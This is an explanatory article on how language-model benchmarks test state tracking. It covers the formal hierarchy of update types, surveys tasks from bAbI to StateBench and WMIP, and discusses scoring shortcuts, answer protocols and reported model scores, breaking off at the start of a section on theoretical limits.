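# State tracking in language-model benchmarks: which tasks require it, how they are scored, and whether models solve it

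## What state tracking is

State tracking means working out what state something is in after a series of changes. For example, someone hides a ball under one of three cups, shuffles the cups and asks where the ball is. A programmer faces a similar problem when reading twenty lines of code to find out what a variable contains at the end. Both problems have a known starting point, a list of changes and a question about the result. Researchers give such problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

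A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given point in the sequence, such as which ball sits under which cup. An *operation* is one step that may change the state. *State tracking* means computing the state that results from applying a sequence of operations to a known starting state. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, a benchmark for very long inputs, use almost the same definition: from an initial state q₀ and transformations m₁ to m_T, compute the final state q_T. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, define it instead as a process, the upkeep of an internal representation that changes as new information arrives. The two definitions can come apart. Somebody who notices that two successive swaps cancel out can skip both and still get the right answer, so a correct final state does not prove that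 the solver held every state along the way. A benchmark can score only the outcome, and the outcome is what the term means below. (An older line of work on "dialogue state tracking" shares the name, but it mostly tests whether a system can answer from what the chat history already contains.)

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that range from a single character to a whole word. As a rule of thumb, an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. It usually covers both the prompt and the reply, so a long list of operations in the prompt leaves less room for working them out in the reply.

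A model may reply with only the final answer, called a *direct answer*, or it may first write out intermediate results, called *written steps* or chain of thought. In state tracking, written steps can serve as a memory, because the model can write down the current state after each operation and read it back. Developers train a *reasoning model* to generate such steps, often at great length, before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this extra computation with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

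### A worked example, and how it differs from retrieval

Suppose slot A holds a red ball, B a green one and C a blue one. Swapping the contents of A and B leaves green in A, red in B and blue in C. Then swapping the contents of B and C leaves green in A, blue in B and red in C.

If we start again and make the same two swaps in the opposite order, swapping B with C gives red, blue, green, and then swapping A with B gives blue, red, green. Changing only the order of the swaps puts a different ball in every slot.

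A prompt for this puzzle would contain only the starting arrangement and the two swaps. It wouldn't state that C holds red. The word "red" appears next to slot A, so a reader who copies that line reports something that stopped being true after the first swap. The state stays small however many swaps there are, because three balls in three slots have only six possible arrangements. Yen and colleagues point out that the memory required for their state-tracking tasks also stays bounded as the input grows. A person with enough time could solve them all perfectly, though missing a single update can make the rest of the computation wrong.

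State tracking is usually contrasted with *retrieval* (or recall), where the answer is already stated in the text and the model has to find it. For the same prompt, "What did slot A hold at the start?" is a retrieval question, while "What does slot C hold now?" requires state tracking.

In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in October 2026 on Jev 1.13.0, a commercial model that chooses among supplied options in a single pass, without generating text. They built day-by-day logs in which a user joins and leaves projects up to sixteen times, with other users' entries mixed in. For each log, they asked what happened on a particular day and which projects the user belongs to after the last entry. Jev answered every question about a particular day correctly. On the questions about final membership, its accuracy dropped once there were two updates to combine,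 and at sixteen updates it was between 53% and 80%. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, answered 96% of the multi-update questions correctly when it wrote out its steps and 77% in a single pass, on logs of up to 8,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that finding each update and combining the updates are separate abilities, but weaker evidence that combining them is what makes a single pass fail. When the researchers deleted the other users' entries, Jev answered every final-state question correctly, even with sixteen updates, so the similar records nearby had caused its errors.

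### Four kinds of update

Some operations are more demanding than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the paper behind the StateBench benchmark, sorts them into four levels by analogy with the ways a program can change a variable.

| Kind of update | Example in code | Formal class |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, and later `x = 2` | aperiodic |
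| Self-update | `x = x + 5` | soluble |
| Swap, or copy by reference | `x, y = y, x` or `x = y` | general finite |

A task with **write-once** variables is a retrieval task, because nothing later in the text can change a variable's value. Finding the line that assigns the value is enough to answer, wherever it appears.

An **overwrite** replaces a value with a new one that the text states outright. The reader can still copy the answer from one place, but it must be the last assignment to x. Every earlier assignment contains an *outdated value*, a value that x once had and that a later operation replaced. Overwrites are easier than the cases that follow, but transformers, the network design underlying most current language models, can still get them wrong. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) reduces the task to a single bit of memory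 and three instructions: write a bit, ignore a bit, and read back the last bit written. Small transformers trained on such sequences kept making occasional errors on unusual ones. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from one token to the next, made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

A **self-update**, such as `x = x + 5`, is an operation whose result depends on the variable's own current value. No single line contains the answer any more, so the reader has to start from the last plain assignment and add up everything since. One missed addition makes the total wrong. The reader can still do the additions in any order and skip every line that does not mention x.

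With **swaps**, however, lines that never mention x can determine its value, because that value may have been in y ten lines earlier and in z before that. The order of the lines also matters, as it did with the three slots. Copying by reference (`x = y`) creates the same dependence on other variables, and a swap can be written as three copies using a spare variable.

StateBench offers a rough check on this ordering. It defines *sensitivity* as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median sensitivity is 0.08 for write-once or overwrite problems, 0.76 for self-updates, and 0.75 for problems with swaps. The large increase comes between overwriting and self-updating, where a variable's history starts to matter. Swaps don't increase sensitivity further, but they add dependence on order and on other variables, which the measure does not capture.

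### The formal version

The mathematical treatment is based on operations rather than states. A *finite monoid* is a finite set M of operations with a rule for composing any two into a member of M. One member, the identity, does nothing. Composition is associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc), so operations can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. The *word problem* for M is to compute the single operation equivalent to a sequence m₁m₂…mₙ. Applying that operation to the starting state gives the final state.

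*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates this with one light switch. The monoid is {0, 1}, where 0 leaves the switch alone, 1 flips it, and composition is addition modulo 2. The word problem is then to determine whether the number of flips is odd.

The four classes in the table differ in what their operations can do when they repeat or follow one another:

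- A monoid is *r-trivial* if xM = yM implies x = y, where xM is the set of everything reachable from x by further operations. No two different elements are reachable from each other, so there is no going back after a change. Overwriting breaks this rule, because x can go from 4 to 2 and then to 4 again.
- It is *aperiodic* if every element x satisfies xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ for some n. Repeating an operation eventually stops making a difference: setting a variable to 4 twice is the same as setting it once. The light switch breaks this rule, since its flips alternate forever, and so does a counter that wraps round. (Self-updates have to wrap round at some maximum value, or the monoid would not be finite.)
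- It is *soluble* if every group inside it is soluble. A group is a set of operations that can all be undone, and a soluble one is, roughly, a group that splits into layers of wrap-round counters.
- *General finite* monoids have no such restriction.

Each class contains the one before it. The match with program variables rests on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite monoid breaks down into a cascade of simple components. These components include flip-flops (memories that hold one value until a new write replaces it), prime-sized counters, and the indivisible groups that put a problem in the hardest class.

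The six arrangements of three slots form the group S₃, which is soluble. One counter records whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and another records how far the row has rotated. (Both two-swap results above are rotations of red, green, blue.) A shell game with three cups, like the one in *MET-Bench* (2025), therefore tests whether a model takes the order of swaps into account, but formally it belongs with the self-updates. The group for four objects is also soluble, so swaps reach the hardest class only with five or more objects.

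That is why the standard hard case is S₅, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each reordering as a list of destinations, so that 42315 sends the first object to fourth place, the second to second place, and so on. Applied to ABCDE, it gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 next gives DBAEC. The single reordering 32514 gives the same result, and finding it is the word problem, more generally called *permutation composition*.

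S₅ is a useful test because many other problems can be converted into it. Li and colleagues cite a 1980s result by David Barrington showing that anyone who can compose permutations of five objects can also simulate any finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) and evaluate any Boolean expression. Circuits of manageable size with a fixed number of layers can solve word problems for soluble groups at any length. If a widely held conjecture is true, S₅ needs more layers as the sequence grows, which would limit what a transformer can do without writing out intermediate steps.

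These classes describe what happens as sequences grow without bound, so they do not rank individual prompts by difficulty. Four swaps among five objects are easy to track, while a thousand overwrites of similarly named variables may not be. It is also unclear how much ordinary text reaches the S₅ level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* argues that researchers have concentrated on the hardest class and neglected the middle ones, which may be closer to what models encounter in practice. It supports this with a measurement on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions with known outputs, where sensitivity clusters at very low and very high values. This suggests that a good deal of real code needs at least self-updates, but it cannot show how often real code needs an S₅-style shuffle, because self-updates and swaps have about the same sensitivity.

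### Why the ability matters

Following a story or a recipe requires some state tracking. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) give the example of a recipe that puts eggs, sugar and flour into a bowl and later refers only to "the final batter"; a reader who has lost track of what is in the bowl cannot make sense of the later instructions. Merrill and colleagues show the structure of S₅ in a list of chess moves, a few lines of Python and a story about five people trading coins, so a model that is weak at tracking shuffled objects could also fail at any of these. State tracking matters most in practice for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Yen and colleagues note that a coding agent must know what the repository looks like after many edits. A file it read earlier may no longer match the one on disk. Keeping the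 whole history in the context window does not solve this by itself. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that full histories were hard to beat on recall questions, but on a benchmark built around changing facts, the best model working from the full history, the small GPT-5.4-Nano, scored only 0.277 out of 1.

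## Choosing a task that requires state tracking

Researchers have tested state tracking with beakers, boxes, dance partners, chessboards and program variables. Almost any subject works, provided that the researcher can compute the right answer and the model can't find it without tracking the state. Shortcuts are common, though, and some well-known tasks allow them.

### Early tasks: bAbI and SCONE

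The bAbI tasks, which Jason Weston and colleagues published in 2015, are short machine-written stories followed by a question. In many of them, people move between rooms, picking up and putting down objects, and the question asks where a person or object is now. Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, write that bAbI involves only limited state tracking and argue that modern models solve it by recognising its templates. BABILong reuses the stories, placing them within long stretches of unrelated text.

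SCONE followed in 2016. In Alchemy, one of its settings, seven beakers hold coloured liquids, and each instruction pours one beaker into another, drains a beaker or mixes its contents. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues used Alchemy to look for state tracking inside two language models, T5 and BART. They trained a small classifier to predict each beaker's contents from the models' internal activations, and it was correct about 75% of the time.

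Kim and Schuster reanalysed that result and found little evidence of state tracking. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states in the test were unchanged from the start. Many of the others were empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. These two easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The classifier was right on 86.8% of them but only 3.1% of the rest.

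### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster designed their own task to avoid these problems. Seven numbered boxes hold up to three everyday objects each, such as a book or a rock. Twelve random operations then put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the …", and its answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others. Each of the 2,200 scenarios has 91 questions (7 × 13), one for every box at the start and after each operation. No operation simply empties a box, because that would let a reader ignore everything before it.

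"Entity Tracking in Language Models" (2023) tests whether models can state what a box contains after a series of operations, and reports accuracy separately for boxes whose contents changed and those whose contents didn't. Without that split, the results would have looked much better than they were. Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial description, so they did well on unchanged boxes and badly on changed ones. In the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat a baseline that guessed from the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven operations on the same box, it still gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases.

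Training on code seems to explain the difference. In a follow-up with six GPT models, the three trained on code, including one not tuned on human feedback, outperformed the three trained mainly on text. After fine-tuning on examples of the task, the much smaller T5 was nearly perfect on new scenarios of the same kind. When its training examples had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of the longer sequences right.

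Two variants of the box task make the operations depend more on context. In one, an instruction can move "the contents of Box 1" without naming them. In the other, two objects can share a noun, such as a big brain and a small brain, and instructions omit the adjective when a box contains only one of them. On both variants, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell quickly towards the guessing baseline as the number of operations grew. The fine-tuned T5 made almost all its mistakes on the context-dependent instructions.

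Researchers still use the boxes task, mostly to study how models arrive at their answers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on it and describes the Llama model as good at problems with several operations. But all three models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

### Swaps and shuffles

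BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 collection of 23 difficult tasks, includes one called Tracking Shuffled Objects. In each problem, a few people hold different objects and make as many swaps as there are people. The question is which object one of them has at the end. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes two safeguards in the problems: everyone takes part in at least one swap, and no pair swaps twice in a row. But the sequences are short, with at most seven swaps. By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark to replace it.

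Their Shuffled Objects task has seven dancers who keep trading partners over a much longer text. Some swaps have a label, such as "Action 1", and a later line may state only that Action 1 repeats. The reader has to look up Action 1 before applying it, so the task requires retrieval as well as tracking.

The highest score was 49.5%, from o3-mini with high reasoning effort. Guessing gives 14.3%, and the other eleven models scored between 1% and 15%. DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, got 6%. Kazemi and colleagues found in the transcripts that models often ran on until their output degenerated, leaving no final answer to score, which explains scores that far below chance. They had also made each task in the benchmark harder until two Google models scored below 70%. The low scores therefore reflect deliberate difficulty and unfinished answers as well as tracking errors, and they come from models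 that are now almost two years old.

Rezaee and colleagues went the other way and made the tasks as simple as they could, while varying the number of updates from zero to ten. They wrote three:

- In **LinearWorld**, three people stand in a line and swap positions. The question is whether one of them is to the left or right of another.
- In **HandSwap**, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap what is in their hands. The question is what one of them holds.
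- In **Lights**, five switches control the lights in three rooms. The question is whether the light in one room is on.

Nearly every model was close to perfect with zero updates, so the wording was not the obstacle. After ten swaps in HandSwap, GPT-4o was still right every time, with or without an instruction to reason first. Its replies grew longer with the number of updates even without that instruction, so its scores in that condition do not measure direct answering. Also after ten swaps, Llama 3 70B scored 62% with written steps and 24% without. Without an instruction to reason, GPT-3.5 dropped from 100% to 45% after just two swaps. Each score rests on about 50 episodes, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

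### Chess positions

A chess game is a sequence of operations on 64 squares, and any chess program can compute the exact position that results. *ChessQA* (2025) gives the model a starting position and a list of moves, in short, medium and long versions. The model must write the final position in FEN, a one-line notation that records every piece, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models from scratch on about ten million games and has them predict the complete position after every move.

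The notation affects what the task measures. *ChessQA* writes a move as two squares, such as g1f3, without naming the piece. The reader has to know which piece stood on g1, which makes the move a copy by reference. In everyday notation the same move is Nf3, where the N identifies the piece as a knight. Rezaee and colleagues had a different reservation about BIG-Bench's chess task, because they wanted to test models in natural language and chess notation of any kind is far from it. Another drawback of chess is that a model may have seen common openings and the resulting positions during training.

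### Variables and code

RULER, a long-context benchmark that Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, has a task called variable tracking. One line assigns a number to a variable, later lines copy it to other variables (`X2 = X1`, then `X3 = X2`), and filler text separates these lines. The model must list every variable that has the number. Each variable is assigned only once, so despite its name, the task amounts to several retrievals in a row.

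CRUXEval comes closer to testing whether a model tracks changes. It has 800 machine-generated Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. In its output-prediction half, the model must give the result of running a function on a given input. The state is the set of variable values, and each line that runs is an operation. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% for Code World Model, which Meta trained on records of running Python programs. Not all of its errors are tracking errors. String outputs made up 73% of its wrong answers but only 46% of all outputs, so some functions may be hard because they manipulate individual characters.

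The test also no longer requires state tracking if the model can run the code. In a pilot for *Codoku* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 worked as a coding agent and solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer runs, with tools switched off. It uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a long run. The other two are about the values of selected variables during the long run, one midway through a loop and one just after it.

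GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort scored 93.0% on the short runs and 77.0% on the long ones. On the variable values, it scored 65.5% midway and 63.5% after the loop. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46.2% on the short runs and about 8% on the midway states. Chen and colleagues warn that a longer input can also change which branches run and how long the answer is, so the drop from 93.0% to 77.0% is not purely an effect of length.

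A program that runs for many steps does not always require a solver to track its state through all of them. In one worked example, a loop reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds an amount to a total for each character. When the input is "01" repeated 501 times, the amount added alternates between 2 and a number that grows by two each time. A solver who notices this after eight or ten characters can calculate the final total, 251,502, without going through the rest.

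### Several constraints and negation

MCST, a benchmark by Sar and colleagues, combines several things to track in one story: who has which object, where people stand on a grid and which way they face. Some sentences describe actions that did not happen, such as Emma not placing a book on a shelf, and these do not change the state. There are 100,847 questions in five levels. The easiest level has two people, three objects and three to five actions. The hardest has a ten-by-ten grid and up to eight people, ten objects and 25 actions, about 40% of them negated.

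GPT-4o scored highest of the 14 models, with 59.3% overall, while human participants scored 94.3%. Its score fell from 78.4% at the easiest level to 34.7% at the hardest. Every part of the task grows from level to level, but the number of actions matters by itself. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.2% with three to five actions and 35.1% with 18 to 25. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the newest models it tested date from 2024.

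Negated actions lowered GPT-4o's score from 72.4% to 49.3% on matched scenarios, and four other models lost about as much. In 500 errors that the researchers examined, the most common mistake was treating a negated action as if it had happened. It is unclear how much of this is a failure of state tracking. Removing every sentence about an action that did not happen leaves an ordinary, shorter problem. A model that misreads those sentences applies the wrong operations and would reach the wrong state even if it tracked state perfectly. Some of the other questions require counting or working out directions on the grid, and models can make mistakes there too.

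### The tasks side by side

The scores below come from different years and settings, so they do not rank the tasks by difficulty.

| Task | State | Operations | Length | Question | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | Where people and objects are | Walk, pick up, put down | Short stories | Where is X? | — |
| Alchemy (SCONE) | Liquids in 7 beakers | Pour, drain, mix | Short instruction sequences | Contents of each beaker | About 75%, classifier on T5 and BART (2021) |
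| Boxes | Objects in 7 boxes | Put, remove, move | 0–12 operations | Contents of one box | Over 25% after 7 changes, text-davinci-003 (2023) |
| Shuffled objects, BIG-Bench Hard | Who holds what | Swaps | One swap per person | One person's object | Over 90% on the whole benchmark (early 2025) |
| Shuffled Objects, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Partners of 7 dancers | Swaps, some by label | Long text | One dancer's partner | 49.5%, o3-mini high (early 2025) |
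| LinearWorld | Order of 3 people | Swaps | 0–10 updates | Left or right? | 96% at 10 updates, GPT-4o with written steps |
| HandSwap | What 3 people hold | Swaps | 0–10 updates | One person's object | 100% at 10 updates, GPT-4o |
| Lights | Lights in 3 rooms | Switch presses | 0–10 updates | On or off? | 98% at 10 updates, GPT-4o with written steps |
| *ChessQA* | Chess position | Moves | Three lengths | Exact final position | — |
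| Variable tracking (RULER) | Variable values | Copies to new variables | Long filler text | Variables with a given value | — |
| CRUXEval | Variable values | Lines of Python | 3–13 lines | Output | 85.0%, Code World Model (February 2026) |
| Longer programs (Chen and colleagues) | Variable values | Lines of Python or C++ | Up to long loops | Output or variable values | 63.5–93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol high (October 2026) |
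| MCST | Possessions, positions, directions | Actions, some negated | 3–25 actions | Nine types | 59.3%, GPT-4o (July 2026) |
| StateBench | Values of 2–16 variables | Four kinds of assignment | 8–64,000 assignments | Full final state | Chance on long self-update and swap sequences, four frontier models (November 2026) |

### How StateBench isolates the kind of operation

If a model does better on the boxes task than on the dancers task, the reason could be the kind of operation, the wording, the number of objects or the length of the text. StateBench, the November 2026 benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, varies the kind of operation and holds most of the other factors fixed.

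Its generator starts with a sequence at the hardest level. This sequence mixes assignments of new constants with swaps, each made of three copies through a temporary variable. The generator then rewrites the sequence for the other three levels. For self-updates, it turns every copy into an addition that gives the variable the same value, wrapping round at a maximum. For overwrites, it replaces every copy with the value the variable would have received. For the write-once level, every assignment restates the variable's initial value.

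Here is a small example with the starting values a = 8, b = 1 and t = 5, where numbers wrap round at 10:

| | Swap | Self-update | Overwrite | Write once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | `b = 3` | `b = 3` | `b = 3` | `b = 1` |
| Line 2 | `t = a` | `t = t + 3` | `t = 8` | `t = 5` |
| Line 3 | `a = b` | `a = a + 5` | `a = 3` | `a = 8` |
| Line 4 | `b = t` | `b = b + 5` | `b = 8` | `b = 1` |
| Result | a = 3, b = 8, t = 8 | the same | the same | a = 8, b = 1, t = 5 |

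The swap, self-update and overwrite versions pass through the same states. If a model can solve the overwrites but not the swaps, the number of variables and the positions of the lines can't explain the difference. The self-updates add some arithmetic, so an addition error may look like a tracking failure. The write-once version never changes a value and checks whether the model can read the format and report values.

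The sequences have between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and the longest prompts are almost a million tokens long. At most 64 assignments in any sequence give a variable a new constant. In a short sequence, these may repeatedly restart a variable's history. When there are tens of thousands of lines, nearly every line copies another variable's value, so histories can become very long.

For each problem, the model either chooses the final state from five options, one of which is correct, or writes it out. Each problem comes in six text formats: code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" in the style of RULER. The copy instruction `TMP <- b` in the code format becomes "Taylor moves to Bob's current location" in the rooms format. The RULER-style format also has lines from an unrelated essay between the assignments.

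Format strongly affects the performance of models without special training on the task. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in RULER's style but close to chance when the same sequences appeared as spreadsheet instructions. Models with seven billion parameters also handled longer sequences in RULER's style. A low score on a benchmark with a single format could therefore reflect trouble with the wording rather than trouble tracking state. The main results for these models use each model's best format, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect on arbitrary text.

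### Can a shortcut answer the question?

A task can look sequential and still be solvable with a simple rule. To check, one can write the rule as a short program, run it on the benchmark and compare its score with the model's.

The simplest rule is to copy the last value mentioned next to the queried item. These two logs differ only in their final line:

```
Log 1              Log 2
A = red            A = red
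B = green          B = green
A = blue           A = blue
B = yellow         swap A and B
```

The rule gives "blue" as the final content of A for both logs. This is correct for the first log but wrong for the second, where the swap moved green into A.

A version of this rule solves Lights, which is an overwrite task. Its switches set the lights to on or off and never flip them, so only the last press that affects the room matters. The models' higher scores on Lights than on LinearWorld are consistent with this. After ten updates, with written steps, Mixtral got 78% on Lights and 41% on LinearWorld, and Llama 3 70B got 98% and 84%. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing doesn't explain the gap, but other differences between the tasks might.

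The basic boxes task has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Each instruction names the objects it affects, so the last sentence that mentions the apple shows where the apple is. A reader can list the contents of Box 1 by checking the last mention of each object. Tang and colleagues found that their models gather the relevant facts once the question appears instead of updating a state along the way, and they suspect that naming the objects explicitly encourages this. Instructions that move "the contents of Box 1" prevent this shortcut because they don't name the objects. If one box is empty, three such moves can exchange the contents of two others, which turns the boxes task into a swap task.

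Another rule is to answer with the initial state, which would have scored 62.7% on the Alchemy data. Rezaee and colleagues included this rule as a baseline. On HandSwap, it was right 29% to 40% of the time after one or more swaps, about the same as guessing among three objects. In LinearWorld, accuracy did not fall when they lengthened the line from three people to five, although they had expected the task to get harder. Their explanation is that with more people, the question more often concerns two whose relative order never changed, so the initial state still gives the right answer.

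They responded by asking only about pairs whose order had changed. This creates a new shortcut. The only possible answers are left and right, so a model that always gives the opposite of the starting order would be right every time. It is safer to include both changed and unchanged cases and report them separately, as Kim and Schuster did.

When operations only add or subtract, a solver can total the changes in any order. Rezaee and colleagues tried a version of LinearWorld in which people move a number of steps left or right instead of swapping places. Models did better on this version, even though it requires arithmetic, because they didn't have to track everyone. In their written answers, they added up one person's moves in a single sum, such as 5 + 3 − 2, and ignored everybody else's. Including multiplication would make the order matter. Starting from 3, adding 1 and then doubling gives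 8, while doubling first gives 7.

Finally, a solver can start from the question and trace backward. The sample question for Shuffled Objects in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* opens with three swaps: Fred and Bob, Fred and Claire, Claire and Bob. Suppose the dance ended there and the question asked for Fred's partner. The last swap doesn't involve Fred, so the solver can skip it. The one before gave him Claire's partner. Claire had not swapped before that, so Fred has the partner she started with, Patrick. The solver only has to remember one name at a time, while working forward through the whole dance means keeping track of one of 5,040 possible arrangements. If the pairs are random, only two swaps in seven involve the person currently being traced, so a hundred swaps reduce to about 29 steps.

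Tracing backward is a milder shortcut than the others because every step still depends on the one before. In theory, the problem stays just as hard. David Barrington's method for turning Boolean expressions into reorderings of five objects produces either no change or one particular cycle of all five, so following a single object is enough to tell which. In practice, a right answer about Fred shows only that the model followed one trail. Asking for the complete final state, as StateBench and *ChessQA* do, requires the model to follow every trail.

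### How much tracking real code needs

A task that passes these checks may still require more state tracking than a model needs in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives evidence that real code often needs the harder kinds of tracking. Many CRUXEval functions are highly sensitive, meaning that a changed value at most steps could alter the output. To measure this, the researchers followed the path each function takes on its given input and unrolled any loops into a list of steps.

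A theorem about long sequences links sensitivity to the kind of tracking. The number of sensitive steps grows in proportion to the sequence's length if the operations include self-updates or swaps that can cycle, but more slowly if they only write or overwrite values.

Sensitivity is a weaker guide to any individual function, because the theorem concerns growth and CRUXEval's functions are short. In StateBench, sensitivity ranges from 0 to 0.91 for overwrites and from 0.04 to 1 for swaps, so the two kinds overlap heavily. A function that sets `a = 3` and `b = 5` and returns both has the highest possible sensitivity, since changing either value changes the output, yet it requires no tracking. CRUXEval's functions are also machine-generated, so they may not resemble the code in a working repository. Counting how often real programs update a variable from its own value, or swap two variables,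 would be a more direct test.

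## Choosing how the model may answer

A model can pass a state-tracking task when it may write down the state after each update, yet fail the same task when it must answer with only a number. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by putting the same 60 questions to 18 models under four sets of rules for answering. Models were correct 31.7% of the time when they answered directly and 88.0% of the time when they wrote out their steps.

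### Sixty questions under four protocols

Each question gives three people between 5 and 20 points, lists some gains, losses and transfers, and asks for one person's final score. Here is one of them, with Leo's running total added on the right:

| Line of the prompt | Leo's points |
|---|---|
| Start: Leo 15, James 18, Carol 15 | 15 |
| Carol gives 2 points to Leo | 17 |
| Leo loses 2 points | 15 |
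| Leo loses 3 points | 12 |

The correct answer is 12. The 60 core items have three, five or seven updates like these. The generator throws out any item in which the queried person's final score equals their starting score, so copying the starting number never gives the correct answer. The prompt also says, incorrectly, that the model can't refer back to the starting scores; the whole text stays in its context window.

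The four protocols differ in the instruction, the token limit or both. With 18 models and 60 items, each protocol produced 1,080 replies.

| Protocol | Instruction | Token limit | Correct | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Give only the final number | 16 | 342 (31.7%) | 217 |
| Reworded instruction | The same demand, repeated in a system message | 16 | 430 (39.8%) | 80 |
| Large budget | Same as direct answer | 512 | 550 (50.9%) | 0 |
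| Written steps | Think step by step, then put the answer on the last line | 512 | 950 (88.0%) | 4 |

Under the 16-token protocols, a reply counted as correct only if it contained exactly one integer and that integer was right. For the 512-token protocols, the table counts a reply as correct if its last integer is right. This difference explains little of the gap, since scoring the direct answers by their last integer raises their total only from 342 to 355.

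Arithmetic explains little of it either. The same models got 84.9% on questions with a single addition or subtraction, also without written steps. They got 90.0% on short lists that assigned people a new colour, location or status, which are overwrites, but only 34.1% on meeting counts that went up or down by one. That fits the difference between overwrites and self-updates, although the overwrite questions may also be easier because they ask for a word instead of a number.

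### Why the instruction mattered more than the token limit

Counting the last integer throughout, the larger budget added 195 correct replies to the original 355. Asking for written steps then added another 400. The scores of individual models show why the budget did so little by itself. This table gives correct answers out of 60 for ten of the 18 models:

| Model | Direct answer | Reworded instruction | Large budget | Written steps |
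|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 55 | 51 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 41 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31 | 39 | 35 | 60 |
| Command R7B | 13 | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 11 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0 | 42 | 60 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 14 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 19 |

The larger budget added 195 correct replies, 191 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B. These models tended to write more than a number despite being told to give only a number, and the 16-token limit cut them off before they reached an answer. The other fourteen models mostly followed the instruction, and with 500 extra tokens they gained only four correct replies in total.

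Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because the 16-token limit cut off all 60 of its replies, so the score doesn't show whether it can track points. With a larger limit it got every item right, but it was free to write steps, so that score doesn't measure direct answering either. With the reworded instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52 within the same 16 tokens, which gives a better idea of what it can do directly.

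Without the four models that the limit cut off most often, the gap is only a little smaller: the other 14 got 39% right when answering directly and 85% with written steps. Twelve of the 18 models scored a perfect 60 with written steps, so lists this short can no longer distinguish good models from each other unless the test restricts writing.

The newest models in the comparison are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning switched off. The comparison does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

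### Longer lists without written steps

Hou and colleagues also extended the direct-answer test with 20 items at each of seven lengths from 10 to 100 updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than two of the 20 items right at any length. GPT-5.2, the best model on the core items at 93%, got 15% of these longer items right.

Most failures at 100 updates were wrong answers rather than truncated replies. Of the 360 replies, 329 contained a single integer, as instructed, and 326 of those integers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is again an exception, because the limit cut off all its replies.

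These results have two limitations. Each length uses new items, so the curve doesn't show the effect of adding updates to the same list. The researchers also tested the longer lists only with direct answers. Testing written steps at 100 updates would have required a higher token limit anyway, because 512 tokens allow only about five per update.

### Why direct answers have a theoretical limit

Experiments show that models do badly without written steps. There is also a mathematical argument that, for some tasks, no standard transformer could do well on long inputs without them, regardless of training.

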